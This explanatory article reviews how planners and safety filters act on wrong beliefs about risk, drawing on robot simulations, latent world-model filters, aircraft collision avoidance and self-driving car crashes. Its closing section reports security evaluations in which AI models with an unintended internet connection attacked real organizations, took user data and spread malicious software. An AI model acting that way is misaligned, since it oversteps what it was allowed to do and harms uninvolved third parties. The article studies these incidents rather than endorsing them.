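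In the unfiltered pole scene with the camera, the planner never reached its limit on the number of attempts, so according to the published algorithm, it must have stopped each time because its own risk estimate was acceptable. Yet 22.5% of those paths exceeded the tolerance, and the paths that did collided in about 92% of runs. Some collisions happened between waypoints, where the planner did not check. But in 12.7% of all cases, the path exceeded the tolerance even at the waypoints.

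The simulated noise had the distribution the planner assumed, so a wrong sensor model cannot explain these failures. Dai and colleagues suggest that the planner sometimes pushed a path into one obstacle while moving it away from another. In the filtered pole scene, the failed paths collided 44 percentage points more often than the ordinary planner's paths for the same tasks. The noise was small, about a quarter of a degree per joint, which is probably why most paths either cleared the obstacles reliably or hit them nearly every time.

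### A robot in a crowded corridor

Serfling and colleagues deliberately made the planner's uncertainty estimates wrong and scored the resulting risk predictions. Their simulated robot travels 36 metres along a corridor 6 metres wide. Three, six or nine pedestrians cross its path, and the same number walk along the corridor. The corridor has no landmarks, so the robot's estimate of its position drifts.

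Twenty times a second, the planner generates 400 random variations on its current plan, each covering the next two seconds. It estimates the probability of a collision at each step of each variation and adds a penalty for it. It then averages the variations, giving more weight to those with lower total cost, and executes only the first action. The researchers compared the predicted risk for the next step with whether the robot was in collision at that step.

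They varied two inputs:

- For localization, they changed the motion noise assumed by the filter that estimates the robot's position. The default setting was 0.2, the overconfident one 0.001 and the underconfident one 0.4.
- For prediction, they changed the reported uncertainty about where pedestrians would go. The overconfident setting started with a hundredth of the default variance. The underconfident one started with five times the default and grew by an extra 20% at each predicted step.

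They used NEES to check these settings in the densest scene, and ran each configuration at least 100 times. The densest scene gave these results:

| Prediction | Localization | Predicted risk per step | Observed collision steps | Runs that reached the goal | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 0.09% | 4.82% | 87.7% | 0.047 | 1.04 |
| Overconfident | Underconfident | 0.04% | 5.31% | 47.3% | 0.053 | 1.16 |
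| Underconfident | Overconfident | 1.59% | 4.06% | 95.4% | 0.035 | 0.13 |
| Underconfident | Underconfident | 0.76% | 4.83% | 67.3% | 0.045 | 0.20 |

Serfling and colleagues conclude from the log loss that overconfident prediction underestimates danger. They also find that when prediction is underconfident and localization is overconfident, the robot hesitates and takes 57 seconds to cross instead of about 47. They argue that when both are underconfident, probability dilution makes the computed risk so low that the robot speeds up and behaves unsafely.

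The first conclusion is well supported. Always predicting zero risk would have given Brier scores of 0.048 and 0.053 in the first two rows, hardly worse than the planner's. Always predicting the observed collision rate would have given a log loss of about 0.2 in both rows, at most a fifth of the planner's. The planner's predictions were clearly better than a constant prediction on both scores only in the third row.

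"Underconfident" is misleading for the other two rows because it describes the inputs, not the resulting risk. The planner underestimated the risk in all four settings of the densest scene, by a factor of 2.6 in the third row and more than 100 in the second. It also underestimated the risk in all eight settings of the two lighter scenes.

### What counts as a collision

Part of this gap may come from how the researchers defined a collision. They counted one whenever the centres of the robot and a pedestrian were less than 0.8 metres apart. This treats each pedestrian as a circle one metre across, so a "collision" could be an uncomfortably close pass. The 4.82% rate in the first row amounts to about 2.3 seconds of a 47-second run.

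According to the printed formula, the planner computed its risk for a square 0.8 metres wide, centred on the robot and inside the circle used to count collisions. The circle's area is 2.01 square metres and the square's is 0.64, a ratio of about 3.1. If pedestrians were equally likely to be anywhere nearby, a planner with perfect uncertainty estimates would therefore predict less than a third of the counted collisions. The difference in area alone could account for the factor of 2.6 in the third row.

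The mismatch can be larger when the estimates are very precise. If a pedestrian is known to be exactly 0.6 metres to the robot's side, the planner computes a risk of zero while the evaluation records a collision. The low predictions in the first two rows may therefore result from the planner's square as well as from overconfidence. Using the planner's square to count collisions would separate the two causes.

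### Whether dilution explains the failures

The evidence for dilution comes from simulations in which prediction was underconfident. Changing localization from overconfident to underconfident in these simulations roughly halved the predicted risk, from 1.59% to 0.76%. The robot's average speed rose from 0.72 to 0.80 metres per second, and the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 95.4% to 67.3%. These results are consistent with dilution, but also with other explanations.

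The same change in localization had a larger effect when prediction was overconfident, cutting success from 87.7% to 47.3%. A large drop therefore doesn't require double inflation. Double overconfidence succeeded more often than either double underconfidence or the default settings, with which 78.0% of runs reached the goal. If wide uncertainty is protective, double overconfidence should have been the most dangerous combination.

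The localization setting may have made the robot's position estimate less accurate as well as increasing its reported uncertainty. The assumed motion noise determines how far the filter spreads its particles, and a corridor without landmarks provides little information to correct them. Success in this study means reaching a region around the goal, so some runs may have failed because the robot got lost. One way to test this would be to leave the filter unchanged and enlarge only the covariance it passes to the planner.

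Observed collisions give weaker support for the claim of unsafe behaviour. They rose from 4.06% to 4.83% of steps, a much smaller change than the fall in success. The paper averages its per-run measures over successful runs only, so these rates exclude the one-third of runs that failed in the doubly underconfident setting. Those runs could have had many collisions or very few.

The formula may also underestimate risk for a reason unrelated to dilution. It samples possible pedestrian positions from a region that extends only 0.4 metres beyond the robot positions in the 400 variations. One step ahead, those positions nearly coincide, so the region is hardly larger than the square. As localization uncertainty grows, more of the robot's possible positions lie outside the region, and the formula leaves out the risk there. With a standard deviation of 0.4 metres in each direction and pedestrians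 equally likely anywhere nearby, it would return about 37% of the correct value. A complete calculation would give the same risk at any level of localization uncertainty, because a uniform crowd is equally dense wherever the robot is.

It is also unclear which threshold the planner applied. The stated constraint limits the collision probability to $1-\sigma$, which is 5% because $\sigma = 0.95$. But the printed rule rejects a plan only if its collision probability exceeds $\sigma$, or 95%. If the software followed that rule, it would almost never have rejected a plan, and any caution would have come from the penalty for predicted risk. Serfling and colleagues propose that the faster driving resulted from the collision probability falling below the threshold. Under the printed rule, this could not explain the faster driving, but a smaller penalty could.

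The paper concludes that planners need calibrated uncertainty estimates. This is plausible, but the experiment has no calibrated case for comparison. The default settings were untuned, and the paper reports no predicted risk, Brier score or log loss for them. Its best-supported result is that predicted risk underestimated the collisions counted in every setting it scored.

### Aircraft with noisier sensors than planned

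Aircraft collision avoidance is well suited to testing wrong sensor assumptions because its designers already rely on many simulated encounters. *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes* (2018) tests the assumption that two aircraft can both see the exact state. The researchers computed a joint policy under that assumption, then added normally distributed errors to two of the policy's inputs, the relative angle and the relative heading. For each pair of noise levels, they simulated 500 encounters and estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision.

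To find how precise the sensors must be, a search algorithm chose which noise levels to try next. It mapped the noise levels at which a transformed collision probability stayed above a threshold of 1, which corresponds to a near-collision probability below about 27%. At 27%, an estimate from 500 encounters has a standard error of about two percentage points. If the true risk were one in a thousand, 500 encounters would include no near-collisions 61% of the time. The experiment can therefore locate the noise level at which the policy breaks down, but it cannot show that a sensor is acceptable.

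Sensor errors can also prevent an aircraft from detecting a conflict. Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*, added normally distributed position and velocity errors to a method for uncrewed aircraft that uses their current states. The probability of detection depended on the size of the errors and the geometry of the encounter, and could fall below 50%.

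Wrong assumptions about the other aircraft can matter as much. *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (2020) computes policies for an aircraft that must stay 400 feet from an intruder whose position it can observe only to within 300 feet. The probability of success was 0.997, 0.976 and 0.76 for three models of the intruder, and only 0.55 in a separate robustness test. The paper presents this last result as a reason to plan for potentially adversarial intruders. The sensor's accuracy stayed the same, so these figures show sensitivity to the intruder's behaviour.

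### Errors on the side of caution

Planners also often overestimate risk. Serfling and colleagues cite several studies in which robots collided much less often than their chance constraints allowed. The successful p-Chekov cases fit this pattern, with a collision rate of about 0.1% against a limit of 10%. Dai and colleagues attribute this partly to a conservative risk estimate and partly to the way the planner divides the allowed risk among waypoints, which can leave some of it unused at one waypoint while another needs more.

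Their later study added a step that moves unused allowance to the waypoints that need it. With the camera in the unfiltered pole scene, the step shortened the average path from 0.85 to 0.80 radians in the cases where it applied, and 69.9% of cases stayed within tolerance both before and after.

A planner's collision rate may fall below the limit because the planner overstates risk, or because the best route is safer than the limit requires. To show that the planner overstates risk, researchers need its predicted risk for the route it took, which many studies leave out.

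### Injected errors and real ones

Serfling and colleagues used artificial errors to separate the planner's response from the many faults of a real perception system. An injected error has a known size, and researchers can repeat the same scene with and without it. This makes cause and effect much easier to establish than on a real street, provided the error affects only what it is meant to affect. The localization setting in their experiment may not have met that condition.

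Injecting errors into a simulation does not measure how often real systems make similar mistakes. The corridor study used one fixed setting for each run, whereas a real camera might work well until the robot turns towards a window. A study that injects such an error only occasionally could produce a good average score and still miss what happens when the error occurs while a pedestrian is nearby. The parts of a simulation that are meant to be correct also contain assumptions, such as the rule for how pedestrians walk around a robot.

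Scaling a covariance also covers only one kind of error, where the robot is too sure or too unsure about a pedestrian it has already detected. If a real tracker misses someone behind a pillar, there is no covariance to scale, and the planner computes no risk from that person.

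## Robot experiments with learned state representations

The planners described so far use beliefs about variables that a designer chose, such as a pedestrian's position or the presence of a spill. But for many household tasks, nobody can write down the right variables. To predict whether an open bag of sweets will spill, a designer would need the position of every sweet and a model of how the bag folds. Researchers therefore train neural networks to compute a state representation from camera images, and the robot uses that representation to check its safety limits.

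### From a belief to a latent state

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such a system from four learned parts:

- An encoder turns the current images and the robot's own position readings into a list of numbers $z$, the latent state.
- A transition model predicts the next latent state $z'$ from $z$ and an action $a$. The encoder and the transition model together form a world model, which engineers train on recordings of a robot's observations and actions.
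- A classifier $\ell(z)$ gives a negative number if the latent state looks like a failure and a positive number otherwise. It learns from images that people have labelled as safe or failed.
- A value function $V(z)$ estimates the lowest classifier output the robot will encounter if it does its best to avoid failure from now on.

The value function satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[V(z')\right]\right\}$$

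The value function $V(z)$ is negative if the robot has already failed or if every available action is expected to lead to failure. In a simulated task with blocks, the classifier flagged a failure only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen over. $V(z)$ was already negative at step 14, when the robot had pushed the blocks so hard that they were bound to fall.

A safety filter checks each proposed action and substitutes a backup action when it predicts a violation. Here, the filter predicts the next latent state $z'$ and allows the action if $V(z')$ is above a small threshold. Otherwise, the robot follows a separately trained safety policy, which chooses actions to keep $V$ as high as possible. Both $V$ and the safety policy are trained inside the world model, so the robot does not have to spill anything more to learn them.

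The encoder replaces Bayes' rule and the classifier replaces the cost function, but there is no list of possible states. The storeroom robot can represent uncertainty about a spill because its designer included spills among the states. If nothing in a latent state varies with the presence of a spill, the classifier cannot detect one or represent uncertainty about it. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, call the first case a "known unknown" and the second an "unknown unknown".

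Latent filters can work well when the images show what matters. Nakamura and colleagues had a robot arm lift an open bag of Skittles, using a policy trained on unsafe lifts from the closed end. The robot spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. The filter also worked with different-coloured Skittles bags and a black tablecloth.

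The method failed with bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer than Skittles bags. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to Skittles bags, while the transition model had learned only how Skittles bags move. They point out that even a perfectly computed value function would only ensure that the robot tries to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

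### Hot wax and an opaque bottle

Kim and colleagues designed two tasks in which a colour camera does not capture something important. In the first, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax at or below 72 °C. Colour images show melting, which often accompanies overheating, but only a thermal camera shows the temperature.

The researchers trained one world model on colour images and another on colour and thermal images, then trained a safety filter in each. They used the thermal images to label failures for both, so the colour-only classifier learned from correct labels. The task policy left the pan on the hotplate, and only the filter could lift it. The filter with thermal images lifted the pan in all 20 of its trials, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 17 of 20.

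The colour-only filter intervened at about 69 °C on average, assuming image brightness rises evenly with temperature, but its backup policy usually did not move the pan.

A simulation in the same paper shows how a policy can learn to do this. A vehicle starts on a hot surface and must leave before it overheats, but its colour images show burn damage only after it has left. The colour-only policy stops the vehicle on the hot surface, which keeps the predicted cost low because no image there shows damage, even as the realized cost rises. The policy with thermal images drives the vehicle away.

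In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice and had to avoid spilling more than five grains. A camera can show spilled rice but not the bottle's contents. A touch sensor on the robot's finger gives information about them. The researchers trained both world models on 650 recordings, half of them with an empty bottle.

The robot then poured from a full bottle 50 times without intervention. Before each short sequence of actions, the world model predicted the probability of a spill. The colour-only model predicted a probability below 20% for more than half of the sequences that caused a spill. The model with touch sensing did this for only one such sequence.

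Kim and colleagues call the colour-only predictions miscalibrated. The count alone does not prove this, because even calibrated predictions can be low before most violations, as in the satellite example. Also, all 50 bottles were full, compared with half of those in training.

Predictions below 20% are hard to justify. If half of all bottles are full and a given pour always spills a full one, anyone who cannot see inside should put the probability of a spill at 50%. A lower figure would be reasonable only if the pour might not spill a full bottle within that sequence, or if the bottle had already been tilted without spilling, which would make it more likely to be empty. A designer who listed "full" and "empty" as possible states could have given the robot the 50% probability directly.

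### Why accuracy hid the missing temperature

Kim and colleagues looked for a test that would reveal such gaps before a robot is deployed. They used mutual information, which measures how much an observation $X$ reduces uncertainty about a safety label $Y$. As a share of the original uncertainty, it is

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, or its uncertainty before the image is seen, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average entropy that remains once the image is known. A value of 0 means the image gives no information about safety, and 1 means it fully determines the safety label.

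To estimate this, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output and used its log loss on new images in place of $H(Y\mid X)$. A better classifier could have a lower log loss, so the estimate is a lower bound. The table also gives the classifier's ordinary accuracy and its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe images.

| Task and input | Normalized mutual information | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
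|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax, thermal | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Rice, colour | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |

When most images are safe, an accuracy of 87% on colour images of wax is little evidence that a classifier can detect overheating. If 15% of images showed overheated wax, a classifier that labelled every image safe would be 85% accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 50% and zero mutual information. At that rate of overheating, the published accuracies imply that the colour classifier detected only about 28% of overheated pans, while the thermal classifier detected nearly all.

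The wax estimates are imprecise because the researchers kept only four of the 40 recordings (10%) for the final evaluation. The difference between 0.221 and 0.801 is still large.

In the rice task, mutual information with the current label also doesn't measure whether a spill can be predicted in time to prevent it. Colour images score 0.962 because spilled rice is visible, but by then it is too late. The researchers therefore ran a second test, in which each world model received three steps of a new recording and predicted whether the next 16 would be safe.

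In the wax task, both models wrongly predicted safety in about 2% of cases. The colour-only model gave false alarms in 14.9% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with thermal images. In one recording, the colour-only model predicted that the wax would overheat while the robot was lifting the pan off the heat.

False alarms only slowed the storeroom robot, but in the wax task the false alarm was about lifting the pan, which would have prevented the violation. If lifting the pan seems as dangerous as leaving it on the hotplate, a safety policy has no basis for choosing to lift it. This probably explains why the colour-only filter intervened but left the pan in place.

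In the rice task, both models were right in about 98% of cases. They disagreed in about 1% of cases, and the model with touch sensing was right in three quarters of those. Most moments in a recording are probably easy to judge, because the bottle is upright or rice is already on the plate. Accuracy averaged equally over all moments can therefore hide errors just before a spill, when the filter has to act.

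### Training with a sensor the robot will not have

One remedy is to use the thermal camera only during training. Kim and colleagues trained a third wax model that received colour images but had to reconstruct both the colour and the thermal images. With this model's filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials without thermal input.

This training cannot add information to a colour image, and the normalized mutual information remained low, at 0.15. However, the model predicted the effects of actions more accurately. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.943, compared with 0.899 for the colour-only model and 0.986 for the model with thermal input. Low mutual information therefore does not by itself mean that a filter will fail.

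The new filter still lifted the pan earlier and less consistently than the filter with thermal input. It intervened at an average of about 67 °C, with a standard deviation of 4 °C, while the filter with thermal input intervened at about 71 °C, with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. Lifting early is harmless in this experiment, but someone who needs the wax at 70 °C would often find it too cold. With such a wide spread, some lifts may also have come after the wax passed 72 °C, and the lift rate counts these as successes.

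With only 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for a perfect lift rate extends down to 80%. The colour-only filter's interval is 4% to 39%, so the improvement is clear even though neither rate is precise.

### The price of a calibrated threshold

For the rice task, the researchers left the world models unchanged and adjusted the probability at which the filter stops a pour. They used conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from labelled cases so that the error rate on similar new cases stays below a chosen level. To allow at most 12% of the pours that would cause a spill, they ranked the 50 recorded spills by predicted probability and set the threshold at the sixth-lowest value.

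The researchers then tested each filter on 50 full and 50 empty bottles:

| Filter | Threshold | Full bottles poured | Empty bottles poured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 2% | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 24% | 14% | 60% |

Both filters allowed spills in 7 of 50 trials, which is consistent with the target. The colour-only model predicted such low risk before real spills that its filter had to stop any pour with a predicted risk of 2% or more. As a result, it blocked 82% of harmless pours, while the filter with touch sensing blocked 40%.

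The colour-only filter allowed nearly the same share of pours from full and empty bottles. A filter that ignored the camera and allowed 12% of pours at random would also meet the safety target, and it would allow almost as many pours from empty bottles. Calibration corrected the spill rate, but the robot still could not tell which bottles were safe to pour.

### Safe predictions in unfamiliar situations

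World models can also wrongly predict safety when their training data doesn't include the danger. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that must avoid two regions, one of which it never enters in the training recordings. When the model predicts the result of driving into that region, the car jumps to a safe place in the next predicted image. The classifier correctly labels that image as safe, but the image is a wrong prediction of where the car would be.

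Seo and colleagues check whether the combination of state and action is familiar, rather than whether the predicted state is, because the model tends to predict familiar states even in unfamiliar situations. They train several small networks, five for the robot experiment, to predict the next latent state. The networks are trained on the same recordings but start from different random settings. Their predictions agree where recordings are plentiful and tend to differ elsewhere.

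If network $k$ predicts a probability distribution $\hat f_k$, the disagreement among $K$ networks is

$$u = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat f_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(\hat f_k)$$

where $H$ is a form of entropy that is easy to compute for these distributions. If all the networks predict the same distribution, $u$ is zero, however wide the distribution is. If each makes a narrow prediction in a different place, $u$ is large. The filter treats any transition with $u$ above a threshold as a failure, and the value function learns to avoid it. The researchers set the threshold using held-out recordings, so that familiar transitions rarely exceed it.

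One experiment tested the disagreement measure on a robot arm that pulls blocks from a Jenga tower. The world model was trained on 720 recordings, only 90 of which included a collapse. The researchers then replayed 50 sequences of actions that had made the tower fall. The tower fell in 82% of replays with an ordinary latent filter and in 8% with the disagreement measure.

This is a large effect, but every sequence in the test was dangerous, so a filter that froze the arm would have scored even better. The filter with the disagreement measure overrode 19% of actions, compared with 8% for the ordinary filter, and the replays do not measure how often it would interrupt safe play.

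The drawbacks of the disagreement measure are easier to judge in a simulated block task with 1,000 starting positions. The failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with the ordinary filter and 20% with the disagreement measure. Compared with the ordinary filter, the disagreement measure raised the share of attempts that ran out of time from 1% to 8% and the share of overridden actions from 7% to 38%.

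The benefit also depends on how much of the danger the recordings cover. In a simulation where a car had to avoid an obstacle, the researchers used 1,000 recordings of careful driving and 50 of random driving. The ordinary filter classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for the new one. When they used 1,000 random recordings instead of 50, the two filters were equally accurate.

The disagreement measure would probably not solve the rice problem. All the networks would learn from the same recordings that a tilted bottle sometimes spills and sometimes does not, so they could all predict the same wide distribution, and $u$ would stay low. Seo and colleagues deliberately remove this kind of uncertainty, because otherwise the filter would stop the robot whenever an outcome was merely random. Their method detects situations missing from the recordings, but the recordings already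 include full bottles that look empty.

Nakamura and Bajcsy co-authored all three robot studies, which use the same model of arm and 15 to 50 trials per condition. Kim and colleagues also chose tasks in which they could control exactly what each sensor reveals. These experiments are good evidence that a missing variable can make a latent filter fail, but they cannot show how often this happens in robots whose engineers chose the sensors to suit the task.

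### When safe and unsafe states look the same

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proves a limit that applies to all of these filters. Suppose the encoder $\Phi$ maps two true states $x$ and $x'$ to the same latent state $z$, and an action $u$ is safe in $x$ but unsafe in $x'$.

1. The filter decides from $z$ and $u$ alone, and these are the same in both cases.
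2. It therefore makes the same decision in both.
3. If it accepts the action, it is wrong in $x'$. If it refuses, it is wrong in $x$.

A better classifier or value function cannot avoid this, and neither can the disagreement measure of Seo and colleagues, because they all depend only on the latent state and the action. Randomizing the decision doesn't help either. If the filter accepts with probability $p$, its chance of error is $p$ in the unsafe state and $1-p$ in the safe one, and these sum to 1 for any $p$.

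When an encoder merges two states, the latent state may not indicate that one of them is dangerous. A robot with an exact belief also has to act the same way in two states it cannot distinguish, but its belief still gives the probability that it is in the unsafe one.

The states may share a latent state because the sensors cannot distinguish them, as with the opaque bottle, or because the encoder discards a visible difference. A second encoder can help only in the latter case.

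In practice, two recorded latent states are almost never identical, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe and $b_j$ unsafe transitions, the overlap is

$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

The overlap is the share of safe transitions that are in cells that also contain an unsafe transition. If 40 of 100 safe transitions are in such cells, the overlap is 40%. To refuse every unsafe transition, a filter that makes one decision per cell must also refuse these 40 safe ones. It can accept the other 60, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions that such a filter must refuse.

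The experiment compared three safety filters in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. A randomly placed block is visible to the camera but doesn't appear in the readings of the ball's position and speed. The first filter puts a safety classifier on a world model trained without safety labels. The second adds the labels to the world model's training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder on the safety labels. Each filter's threshold was calibrated to accept at most 2% of unsafe actions.

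| | World model alone | Labels added to world model | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, block hazards only | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of unsafe actions overall, but the first accepted 15% of those that were unsafe only because of the block. Its overall rate was low because it could detect other hazards, such as walls. A filter can therefore be calibrated on average and still have a high error rate for a hazard that its latent state omits.

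The researchers also built 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball and action but the block in different places, so that the action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The first filter refused both scenes in 484 pairs and accepted both in 116, so it made exactly one error per pair, as the proof requires. The camera images showed the block, but the world model's encoder had discarded it. The filter with the separate encoder was right about both scenes in 86% of pairs.

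Overlap is useful for comparing encoders but does not predict how many safe actions a real filter will refuse. Overlap depends on the size of the cells into which latent states are grouped. With twice as many cells, it fell to about 85% for the first design and 37% for the third. Trained classifiers can also make different decisions within a cell, which is why the first filter refused 30% of safe actions instead of 96%.

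Refusals also depend on how well the classifier learns. A classifier given the full true state refused 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% for the separate encoder. The results come from one maze and one type of world model, with a single training run for each of the first two designs.

The filter with the separate encoder cut the share of runs ending in a wall collision from 37% to 6%, and the planner still reached as many goals as it did without a filter. The other two filters cut wall collisions to 1% or less, but they left the ball stranded in more than 60% of the runs in which it could have reached the goal.

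## Incident reports in which a system acted on a false picture of its situation

In the robot experiments, researchers chose the hazards and could count every violation. Outside the laboratory, detailed comparisons of what a system computed with what was true mostly come from accident investigations. Case reports can show that a failure happens and how it unfolds, but not how often it happens, because investigations usually begin after harm has occurred. For example, a car's misclassification of a pedestrian who has already reached the kerb would not lead to a report.

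The cases here are two collisions involving self-driving cars and a group of security tests at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. There is no evidence that any of these systems used a constrained belief-space planner, so there is no planned cost to compare with the harm. But each one had something that served as a belief and a rule that depended on it:

| Case | In place of a belief | In place of a constraint | True state |
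|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, 2018 | One class and one predicted path per object | Steer or brake if a predicted path crosses the car's | A woman walking a bicycle across the road |
| Cruise robotaxi, 2023 | An inferred type of collision | Stop or pull over, depending on the type | A woman under the car |
| Claude models, 2026 | The prompt and the model's written reasoning | Attack only systems in the exercise (implied, not stated) | Computers of real organizations |
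| Anthropic's evaluators, 2026 | The assumption that the test environment was sealed | Leave out the usual safeguards only in a sealed environment | An open internet connection |

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), uses the car's data to reconstruct what the software computed.

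The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, or about 20 metres per second. The software classified each object and used the class to predict the object's path. It usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an object of unknown type ("other") as stationary. It also used the object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever the class changed.

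| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
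| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Uber's software did not place the pedestrian in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. The sensors had measured successive positions that showed she was crossing the road, but the software deleted this history each time it reclassified her. A tracker that estimated position and velocity separately from class could have preserved her sideways motion through these changes. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes.

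The software also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a path from a person's observed motion only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

The lost time mattered because Uber had limited how hard the software could brake. Deceleration could not exceed 7 m/s² or increase faster than 5 m/s³, so stopping from 20 m/s took about 42 metres. At the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact, so it could have stopped within those limits. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 22 metres away, and the same braking would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph.

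When the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres. The software then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The NTSB named the human operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, rather than the misclassification, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators contributed. The software did not brake in time because it had a false picture of the situation, but the death also required the operator, who was supposed to catch such errors, to fail.

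### San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how the company had dealt with regulators and the media.

According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the taxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before the first collision. The other car was in the adjacent lane, one car length ahead. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the taxi's sensors registered that car hitting the woman, and that the taxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her too. Exponent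 concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident.

The taxi then misclassified the collision as a side impact. It was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact, but this collision required an emergency stop. Carrier Management (2024) reports that Exponent found two further errors: the taxi failed to detect where the woman was, and it was wrong about its own position. According to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the taxi stopped after the impact and then moved again with the woman underneath. It dragged her 20 feet (about 6 metres). She was injured but survived.

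Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact but terrible if a person is under the car, so a single best guess about the collision was a poor basis for the decision. Suppose dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a traffic lane, and pulling over has no other downside. Then the car should stay where it is whenever the probability that someone is underneath exceeds 0.1%. The car had just tracked a pedestrian into its path, so a probability estimate that combined this with the impact readings would almost certainly have exceeded 0.1%.

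The public evidence on this case is less direct than in Tempe. Exponent worked for Cruise, whose car it was investigating. Koopman (2024) analyzes the accident using the two commissioned reports and notes that the published technical report is redacted. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly on the grounds that Cruise had not told officials about the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident.

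The NTSB is investigating a more recent crash in Santa Monica, in which a Waymo car hit a student, who reported minor injuries. Federal vehicle-safety regulators opened their own evaluation on January 28, 2026. The crash cannot yet serve as a third case because the NTSB's notice does not give a cause and so is not evidence of a perception error.

### Security tests with an open connection

Anthropic uses capture-the-flag exercises to measure how well its models can carry out cyberattacks. In these exercises, a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. In the exercises that went wrong, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company, had left a connection open.

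Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three incidents in which models gained access to the systems of real organizations. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six involved in these incidents. On September 9, it disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

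| Model | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, and took user data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated organization's system, then stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into a third party's system after failing to abandon the exercise |

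The July figures work out to one run in about 23,500. This rate is not the probability that a model with an open connection will attack a real organization, because four of the six runs repeated one exercise, with the same coincidence of names. The number of runs with an open connection that could lead to a real target is also unknown.

The first search also missed the transcripts that contained the January incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many with no connection to cybersecurity, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Dividing seven by 481 million would give an even less meaningful rate.

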